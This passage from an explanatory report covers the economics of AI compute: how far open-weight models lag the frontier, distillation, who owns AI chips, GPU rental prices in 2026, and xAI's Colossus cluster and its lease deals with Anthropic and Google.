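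The number of operations a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. Over three years that makes compute about 2.8 times cheaper, which multiplies the 27-fold saving in the example. At $2 per GPU-hour, the GPT-4-sized run would cost about $28 million, and matching it three years later about $370,000.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. Under the performance effect, a given budget reaches a higher level of performance. A university with $1 million can now train a model that once took a company's whole budget, but a company with $1 billion can use the same improvements to train a model with capabilities nobody has had before. The largest investors therefore tend to find new capabilities first, and smaller developers get them later,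 once they cost less to reproduce.

If a future capability is dangerous, such as help with designing biological weapons, the largest developers will probably be the first to develop models with it, and others will be able to do so later. Pilz and colleagues want governments and developers to use the interval to prepare defences. Its length depends on the rates in the table. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that falling compute requirements also weaken any fixed limit on training compute.

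The argument depends on two assumptions that don't always hold: that everyone gets the same improvements and that better performance remains worth having. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and once a task has a ceiling like that, the leaders have little room to improve and smaller developers catch up. Leaders may also keep their best methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for a given capability differs by up to 61 times because of technology specific to each developer. Improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period the paper covers, while the compute used at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. On those figures, a newcomer that buys as many chips as a leading developer may still get a much worse model.

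### How far behind are open-weight models?

The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues gives a rough idea of the lag to expect if developers differed only in compute. On its scale, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability (0.168 × ln 10), and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. A follower with equally good methods but a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore be about eight months behind. Repeating the calculation for each Llama family separately gives lags of six to ten months. A tenfold gap is realistic. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

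The measured lag is somewhat shorter. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on the ECI, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. This method favors open models, since one can count as having caught up while still scoring slightly lower. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

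Even six months may understate how far open-weight models lag. They tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from testing degraded versions of open models, which outside hosting companies sometimes serve. Leading developers also hold back some of their strongest models, which have no ECI score because outsiders can't test them.

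The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, measured in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, after the four-month measurement had ended. Ten weeks before the release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). K3's high scores come from tests of other skills, so they don't contradict him.

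These measurements fit Pilz and colleagues' prediction fairly well. Followers keep reaching what the leaders had a few months ago, while the leaders keep advancing. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so there's no sign that cheaper training is letting open models catch up. But open-weight models are an imperfect stand-in for developers with less compute. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed, so the lag partly reflects developers' choices about what to publish.

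### Do small developers gain as much?

The standard estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Hans Gundlach and other researchers at MIT tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced, at several scales. According to Epoch AI, the modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM for the same result at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold.

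Almost all of that gain comes from two changes. The switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of it on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training data. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the researchers' summary, reports that most of the other innovations they tested gave small efficiency gains that didn't grow with scale and totaled less than tenfold.

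If this is right, part of what looks like steady progress in algorithms comes from running a few good algorithms on more and more chips. A developer that stays small misses most of that gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from algorithms could be only about 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware over the same period. This is another reason to distrust the bottom rows of the table, where the follower's run has shrunk by a factor of a thousand or more. The problem matters less to someone buying 10,000 GPUs, who can train at scales where the large compute savings apply.

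The evidence for the 20,000-fold figure is limited. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. They also didn't test better data or post-training, and better data may help small runs as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that the pattern may come from the industry's choices. Developers expected more compute every year, so they looked for methods that work well at large scale, but developers short of chips might have found different ones.

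Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the advantage of having more compute will shrink, which favours followers. A language model's prediction error falls towards a floor as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute removes a similar share of the error that remains above the floor, so the improvements get smaller. Eventually, they argue, even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will have little advantage in capability, and "meek" models with limited budgets will come close to the best.

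The meek-models argument is weakest in its step from prediction error to capability. Gundlach and colleagues offer benchmark evidence that capability rises as prediction error falls. But in the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so a tenfold advantage in compute adds as much capability at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The argument also applies to models that learn to predict text from a fixed source, whereas leading developers now put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning, which has a different objective. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concedes that secret advances at the leading firms could slow convergence considerably, but holds that it continues in the long run if some progress is shared. The lag of open-weight models has been roughly constant so far, which gives little support to convergence but doesn't rule it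 out later.

### Learning from stronger models

Followers can copy the leaders' methods, sometimes quickly. A small academic team built a system that came close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite having little public information about it. But leaders also read published research and hire from smaller developers, so Epoch AI doubts that copying does much to close a tenfold gap in compute.

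Distillation helps latecomers more than leaders. In its original form, a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token, which contain much more information than the single right answer. A developer without access to those probabilities can have the teacher write out answers, including its reasoning, and train the student on the text. Either way, the student learns from good answers that the teacher's developer has already paid to discover, instead of having to find them by trial and error.

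DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, a language model called BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. In 2025, DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen models. It used 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, which is roughly 0.03% of the number used to pre-train DeepSeek's V3. The best student, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition on which R1 scored 79.8%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. The Qwen models had already been pre-trained, so the 4 billion tokens are only what DeepSeek used to add a skill to an existing model.

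Distillation can bring very large gains on a single test, but the gains shrink when the student model has to be good at many things. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs across a broad range of abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. That may be why the measured lag is somewhat shorter than the eight months that a tenfold gap in compute would suggest.

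Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Outsiders disagree about how much distillation matters. The newsletter Interconnects argues in *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that distillation from American models accounts for at most a small part of the ability of Moonshot's K3 model, and credits the company's work on data, algorithms and training environments.

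Distillation also has limits that more chips or more examples won't remove. The follower still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task. It also needs a stronger model to learn from, so distillation mainly helps it catch up and does little to help it move ahead. Leading developers can also reserve their best models for themselves or selected customers, which would leave followers learning from older models.

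## Who controls the world's AI chips, and how can an outsider get them?

Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All except Meta run large cloud businesses that rent some of their chips to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their compute this way, so an outsider who wants to rent chips must compete with them.

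Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's AI compute. Almost 4 million of those came from Google's own TPUs, whereas the other hyperscalers got most of their compute from Nvidia. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or chips rented abroad.

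Most companies don't publish how many chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For 2025 it attributes 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle. Roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute belongs to neither the hyperscalers nor Chinese companies, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who owns it.

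### Which developers use the most?

Epoch AI also estimates how much compute five leading American developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
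| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time, and it reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. How many chips that represents depends on their type. A megawatt can power about 690 H100s or 480 of the newer GB200s, including the rest of the computing equipment. Each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the figure in the table.

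The Anthropic estimate relies on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor that may not be neutral, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic also spent only 42% as much on cloud computing as OpenAI in 2025, less than the power figures would suggest. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have used cheaper chips or grown late in the year, among other explanations. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million is plausible.

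For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts from the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumes that 69% were running, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind. For Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's frontier AI division, it starts from 2.3 million owned, assumes that 74% were running, assigns about half of those to the division, and adds a little rented capacity. Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see, and neither publishes the split. Epoch AI says its figure for Meta's split is rough. Its interval for SpaceXAI is much narrower because most of SpaceXAI's chips were in two well-studied data centres in Memphis.

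The gap between the top developers has probably changed since then. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. At that rate it would spend close to $40 billion a year, compared with the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI had committed for 2026.

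### How much room for growth is left?

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold around 20 million by the end of 2025, but some were not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The five developers' share would be 38% in the first case and 51% in the second. Epoch AI concludes that they probably had less than half, which is true in the first case but not the second.

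The remaining chips run recommendation systems, smaller developers' language models, open-weight models, image and video generators, and models for biology and robotics. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore grow faster than the world's supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI illustrates how long that could last by supposing that the two together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples:

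share after n years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^n

The share grows by a third each year, so it doubles from 20% to 40% in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If the whole group of five started at 38% and grew at the same pace, its share would reach 100% in less than three and a half years.

More recent data make the limit look closer. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, but Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds growth of only 2.6 times in the most recent year measured. If the world's compute grows 2.6 times a year instead of 3, the two companies' share doubles in about 19 months and reaches 80% in a little over three years. But the companies may not keep quadrupling their compute. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year, and with rental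 prices rising, each dollar buys less than it otherwise would.

Once the leaders have taken most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth at that point would require worldwide capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Without that speedup, AI would still progress, since chips would keep improving and companies could train new models on the compute they had. But an outsider would find very little spare capacity, and much of the remainder is already committed under long-term contracts.

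### Buying, renting and borrowing

A company with enough money can buy chips from Nvidia, often through a server manufacturer. It then needs a building with suitable power and cooling, and time to install everything. CoreWeave, a neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out AI chips), said in May 2025 that it took about three months to get delivered hardware into service. Later that year it had cut this to weeks. A first-time buyer will probably take longer. Google's TPUs are becoming an alternative to Nvidia's chips, because Broadcom, which supplies them, planned to start selling them to outside customers. Anthropic was due to be among the first buyers.

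Renting avoids the construction work. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest cloud companies, and neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius offer the same Nvidia chips. Customers can sign a multi-year contract or pay a higher hourly price for chips on demand. OpenAI mostly uses long contracts. It rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave and has signed deals with Google and Amazon. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX. Together, they already buy from most of the large suppliers a newcomer would approach.

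They are also signing deals with very new suppliers. The Business Times' *Anthropic inks US$10 billion computing deal with new cloud startup*, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to pay $10 billion for computing capacity from Volta, which former Brookfield Asset Management executives had founded that January. Volta confirmed a six-year contract of that size with an AI laboratory but wouldn't name the laboratory. The capacity will come from Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips in a 133-megawatt data centre in Norway. Volta's partner there is Bitdeer, a bitcoin mining company that is converting some of its sites to AI.

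The deal is large for Volta but fairly small for Anthropic. The site's capacity is less than a tenth of what Anthropic is thought to have had at the end of 2025, and the six-year price is about what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If a leading developer is willing to sign for a site this small with a seven-month-old company, there are few suppliers so small or new that an outsider won't have to compete with leading developers for their capacity.

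A buyer without enough cash can borrow against the chips. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius borrowed about $775 million in July 2026, secured by its installed GPUs and the payments its customers had contracted to make. The contracts matter because chips lose value as newer ones arrive. A newcomer building a cluster for its own research has no such contracts to offer, so it would probably have to pay more interest, borrow less or find a wealthy guarantor. Large companies with other assets can borrow far more. Elon Musk said in October that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres.

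Chip makers also invest in their customers. Nvidia is one of Volta's backers, and Volta helps its clients finance chip purchases. Nvidia has also been in talks to help OpenAI lease a 10-gigawatt site in Ohio, according to The Business Times. An investment from Nvidia gives a newcomer cash and may reassure lenders, but it also makes the newcomer more dependent on its main supplier.

### What limits the supply?

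A handful of manufacturers make the parts every AI chip needs. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, including those Nvidia designs, so a buyer that switches brands may still be waiting for the same factories. The United States imports nearly all the AI chips its technology companies use domestically. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reports that American imports of large computers, a category that includes most GPUs and TPUs, recently reached an annual rate of more than $500 billion, up from $200 billion a year earlier. An industry analyst cited by Epoch AI says a TPU shortage forced even Google to buy large quantities of Nvidia GPUs.

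Even so, supply is growing quickly. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. Memory matters most for serving AI agents, because the chip needs quick access to a long record of each agent's work. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that one Nvidia GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s on Epoch AI's index for this kind of work, although its lead in peak arithmetic is much smaller. In a test with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 reached only about half the throughput the index predicted, so the true ratio may differ. Still,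 a latecomer that can get only older chips will need many more of them to serve the same number of users.

Electricity is the third constraint. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would supply roughly 1.5 million American homes, and the company forecasts more than 10 gigawatts for 2027. This demand for power helps explain why bitcoin miners, whose sites already have large power connections, have become useful partners.

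Money seems to be a smaller obstacle for the leaders, for now. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. But the hyperscalers are finding it harder to pay from their own income. They spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, and Understanding AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on them than their operations bring in.

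Who gets AI chips depends on suppliers, large customers and governments as well as price. Google reserves about half of its AI compute for itself before cloud customers can rent any. Large customers book capacity years ahead, leaving latecomers with what remains. Nvidia can also influence who rents its chips after selling them. It has told its cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services under future contracts to non-Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report relayed by IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. Governments also restrict where suppliers may send advanced chips.

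The leading developers also have to ration compute internally. Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers use its models most, according to a source familiar with the matter cited in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

### Rental prices in 2026

Rental prices normally fall as chips age and better ones appear, but in 2026 they rose. Epoch AI put the increase at about 30% by May and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. The table gives later prices per GPU-hour. The Silicon Data figures come from 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. The figures from Liquid Compute, a startup building an exchange for computing capacity, come from The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

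| Chip and data source | Earlier price | Later price |
|---|---|---|
| H100, Silicon Data | just under $2 (January 2026) | nearly $3 (August 2026) |
| B200, Silicon Data | just under $5 (January 2026) | $5.50–5.80 (August 2026) |
| B300, Liquid Compute | $4.55 (November 2025) | $7.72 (end of October 2026) |
| H100, Nebius on demand | $3.85 (September 2026) | $4.50 (October 2026) |
| B300, Nebius on demand | $7.85 (September 2026) | $9.50 (October 2026) |

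Sources differ on how much GPU rents have risen. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, citing Ornn Data, reported in October that B200 rents had climbed 120% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Silicon Data's prices imply a rise of less than 20% by August. The difference may come partly from the extra months and partly from the mix of contracts, since a small on-demand cluster costs much more than a large one booked for years. The two sources are closer on the H100, with rises of about 50% and 35%.

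The increases make a latecomer's training run more expensive. At the price Nebius has charged since October, the imaginary buyer's 90-day run on 10,000 H100s would cost about $97 million instead of $32–65 million, though a customer of that size could expect a discount.

High rents also make ownership look attractive. A B300 system costs about $600,000 outside China, according to the same Financial Times report. That is $75,000 per GPU if the system holds eight, as a standard B300 server does. At about $7 an hour, renting one GPU continuously would cost that much in roughly fifteen months. An owner would take longer to recover the purchase price, because owners also pay for the building, electricity, staff and interest, and some chips will sit idle.

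Prices fell modestly near the end of the year after a steep rise, and it's too early to tell whether the falls will last. Liquid Compute's B300 price fell to $7.19 in November, after new American rules left Asian data centres with capacity they had expected to rent to Chinese customers. SpaceX then cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis report cited in Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. That brought small customers closer to the rates Anthropic and Google had been getting.

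### What if suppliers are paying their own customers?

Concentrated supply gives a few companies a lot of influence over their competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic, a competitor of its own AI laboratory, and could keep more of them when the contracts expire. Nvidia responds to worries about concentration by saying that its customer base is broadening. It reported that buyers other than the hyperscalers led its data-centre growth in the quarter ending January 2026. That is only one quarter, but it shows that smaller buyers were getting chips.

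Circular financing raises a different worry. Suppose a chip maker invests in a new cloud company. The cloud company signs a contract with an AI developer, borrows against it, and spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker books the sale as revenue, although some of the money was its own. If the developer then earns less than expected, it may be unable to pay the cloud company, which in turn can't repay its lenders. The lenders then have to sell the chips while rental prices are falling, and the chip maker loses both a customer and its investment. The Business Times notes that critics have made this complaint about several deals involving OpenAI and Anthropic, because such links could magnify losses if demand falls short.

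How much this matters depends on how much of the money is circular. Volta announced $300 million in venture funding on the same day as its $10 billion contract. Even if Nvidia had provided all of that funding, it would equal 3% of the contract's value, so Volta must get most of the money it needs from lenders and Anthropic's payments. The larger risk here is probably Volta's debt, together with its dependence on a single customer.

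Suppliers point to demand. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in November that hyperscalers and neoclouds were using all the computing capacity Nvidia had supplied, and that some customers were renewing contracts for older chips at up to twice the original price. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but the independent price data are consistent with her account. They also weaken the investor Michael Burry's accusation, made in late 2025, that hyperscalers were understating their costs by overestimating how long chips stay useful. Andreessen Horowitz found that every GPU it tracked was renting for at least 9% more than it would if its value fell evenly over six years.

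Understanding AI argues that the case for a bubble is weaker than it was a year ago because AI revenue has more than kept pace with investment. It cites an estimate from the research firm Exponential View that industry revenue reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times the rate a year earlier. That total could count some money twice if it includes both what users pay developers and what developers pay for chips. Growth also shows signs of slowing. Among 85,000 businesses that use the payments company Ramp, the share paying for Anthropic's services has barely risen since July, and the share paying for OpenAI's has been flat since mid-2025, though existing customers are spending more.

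A fall in demand would hurt latecomers that had borrowed to buy chips at 2026 prices, because they would still owe the money while the chips lost value. Latecomers that rented on short contracts could find capacity cheaper and easier to get.

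## What did xAI gain from building a giant cluster?

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within about two years it had a model at or near the frontier. It got there by buying chips on a scale that few established companies had tried. By late 2026 its successor, SpaceXAI, made most of its money by renting chips to developers with better models.

### From a pause letter to 100,000 GPUs

Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. About two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it that month, although he was already preparing to compete with those laboratories. In April, Business Insider reported that he had bought about 10,000 GPUs for an AI project at Twitter, the social network he later renamed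 X.

Ten thousand GPUs was a modest number even then, since OpenAI had probably used 25,000 for GPT-4. xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023. The next year it built a much larger cluster, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, which opened with 100,000 H100s.

xAI brought the first cluster of Colossus online in 122 days and the first cluster of its second site, Colossus II, in 91, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI, filed the document before selling shares to the public. SpaceX compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on undeveloped land. The comparison slightly favours xAI, which put Colossus inside an old appliance factory and so didn't have to put up a building. Still, Nvidia said that training began only 19 days after the first rack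 of chips arrived, which is very fast.

Electricity was the harder problem. The computing equipment for 100,000 H100s needs about 145 megawatts. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power supplier, didn't approve xAI's request for 150 megawatts until November 2024, when the cluster was already running. xAI filled the gap with gas turbines that arrived on trailers. It also installed large Tesla batteries to absorb sudden swings in power demand when thousands of chips start and stop work together.

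xAI ran the turbines without air-pollution permits, on the view that machines that stay on a site for less than a year don't need them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented the civil rights organisation NAACP, argued that the Clean Air Act has no such exemption for turbines of this size. In spring 2025 it photographed 35 of them from the air. They emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and the nearest homes are in a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had a lot of industrial pollution. The county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first ones started up. If the opponents were right about the law, part of xAI's speed came from skipping a step that a more cautious builder would have waited for.

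xAI expanded the cluster just as quickly. In July 2025, Musk said Colossus had 230,000 GPUs, including 30,000 of the newer GB200s. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports that SpaceX's total computing capacity was 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September 2026, up from 0.6 a year earlier.

SpaceX also claims to be the first company with a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster. That description is generous, because in the same filing SpaceX puts the combined capacity of Colossus and Colossus II at about 1.0 gigawatt. The first site accounts for more than 300 megawatts of that, so the second had about 0.7 gigawatts in June 2026.

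### How good were the models?

xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus, with about ten times the compute of Grok 2 by its own account, and released it in February 2025. In xAI's tests it beat GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI employees objected to one of the charts. It credited Grok 3 with its most common answer from 64 attempts at each question, but showed only single-attempt scores for OpenAI's o3-mini.

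Grok 3 also did well in independent evaluation, with an early version taking first place in LMArena's user votes. It held the lead for five weeks at most, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached a similar level on other tests.

Grok 4 followed in July 2025 and was probably xAI's high point. It scored 73 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 70 for both OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also scored 15.9% on the second puzzle set from ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests models on visual puzzles most people find easy. That was nearly twice the best earlier score by a commercial model. METR, which measures how long a software task a model can complete half the time, estimated an hour and 50 minutes for Grok 4 and about an hour and a half for o3. That difference may not be real, because METR's range for Grok 4 ran from 48 minutes to almost four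 hours. Still, three organisations using different methods all found Grok 4 level with the best models or slightly ahead.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed Grok 4 on both the Artificial Analysis index and METR's measure within a month.

SpaceX tells investors that Grok reached frontier-level performance in scientific reasoning within two years of its first release, faster than other providers had reported. The claim rests on a single benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions. The two-year period also began in late 2023, when a newcomer could learn from everything the leaders had published and hire people they had trained. OpenAI didn't have that help with its first models, so the comparison reflects the advantage of following more than xAI's methods.

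Progress then seems to have slowed. Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would come out in the first quarter of 2026. It was at least two months late, since SpaceX's filing of 1 June still described it as in training at Colossus II. In July SpaceX released Grok 4.5 instead. Reuters wrote in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had so far overshadowed Grok (*SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, KSL). Mike Nicolls, the president of SpaceX's AI division, told employees at a meeting in November that they were falling behind Anthropic, according to a New York Times investigation relayed in IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026).

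### Users and revenue

SpaceX counted about 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features in March 2026, up from 89 million in December. That count includes people who use Grok inside X, and SpaceX warns that its account figures may include fake and automated accounts. Grok and X together had about 550 million monthly users, so roughly four in five didn't use the AI features in a given month, even though the features were built into a product they already used.

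The financial results were much less impressive. The table shows results for SpaceX's AI segment, which also includes X. The 2025 and first-quarter figures come from SpaceX's filing, and the later ones come from SiliconANGLE (2026), The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*, and KSL.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $3.2 billion | –$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
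| First quarter of 2026 | $0.8 billion | –$2.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.6 billion | –$1.3 billion | – |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.6 billion | +$0.4 billion | $16.4 billion |

In 2025 the segment lost about two dollars for every dollar of revenue, before counting most of the cost of new data centres. The improvement in 2026 came almost entirely from renting out chips. New cloud contracts brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE. Without them, the segment's revenue would have been a little under $1 billion, not much more than in the previous quarter.

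The same thing happened on a larger scale in the third quarter. SpaceX told the regulator that one unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its total revenue. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that identifies the customer as Anthropic. That was about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue. SpaceX's purchase of the coding tool Cursor and wider use of Grok also contributed. The segment made its first operating profit of the period, $431 million, but spent more than twice its revenue on new equipment.

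### From laboratory to landlord

Musk had begun combining his companies before the leases. xAI acquired X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service, and its segment earned $4.4 billion from operations in 2025, about $2 billion less than the AI segment lost.

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Soon afterwards Musk said xAI would stop being a separate company and become part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, as The Insider's *Anthropic договорилась о сделке со SpaceX Илона Маска* reports. According to Reuters, SpaceX had already moved its own training to Colossus II.

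The deal surprised people partly because Musk had criticized Anthropic in February. He wrote that its Claude models were biased against several groups and "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). After the lease, he said Anthropic's leaders had impressed him.

By SpaceX's June filing, the arrangement had grown to about 325,000 GPUs across both sites, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Google signed a contract on 5 June. It agreed to pay $920 million a month, or about $30 billion in all, for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). SpaceX also rents capacity to Reflection AI, a smaller developer.

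Anthropic then expanded its contracts several times. Its prospectus, filed on 26 October, puts the total cost at up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the compute, which Anthropic expects in December. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) summarises the terms.

| Contract | GPUs | Monthly fee | Fee per GPU-hour | Earliest end |
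|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | 325,000 | $1.25 billion | $5.30 | November 2026 (since replaced) |
| Google | 110,000 | $920 million | $11.50 | end of March 2027 |
| Anthropic, October terms | – | $3.1 billion | – | late April and late June 2027 |

The fees per GPU-hour come from simple division, assuming 730 hours in a month. They cover processors, storage and networking as well as GPUs. The gap between Google's rate and Anthropic's probably reflects newer chips, since Colossus 1 held mostly H100s and H200s.

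The cancellation dates matter more than the headline totals. Anthropic and SpaceX can't cancel during initial periods that run to January and March 2027. After that, either company can end each agreement with 90 days' written notice. If Anthropic left at the first opportunity, it would owe the full fee for five to seven months from December, or about $16–22 billion, which is less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion. Infobae notes that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable, so its SpaceX commitment is unusually loose.

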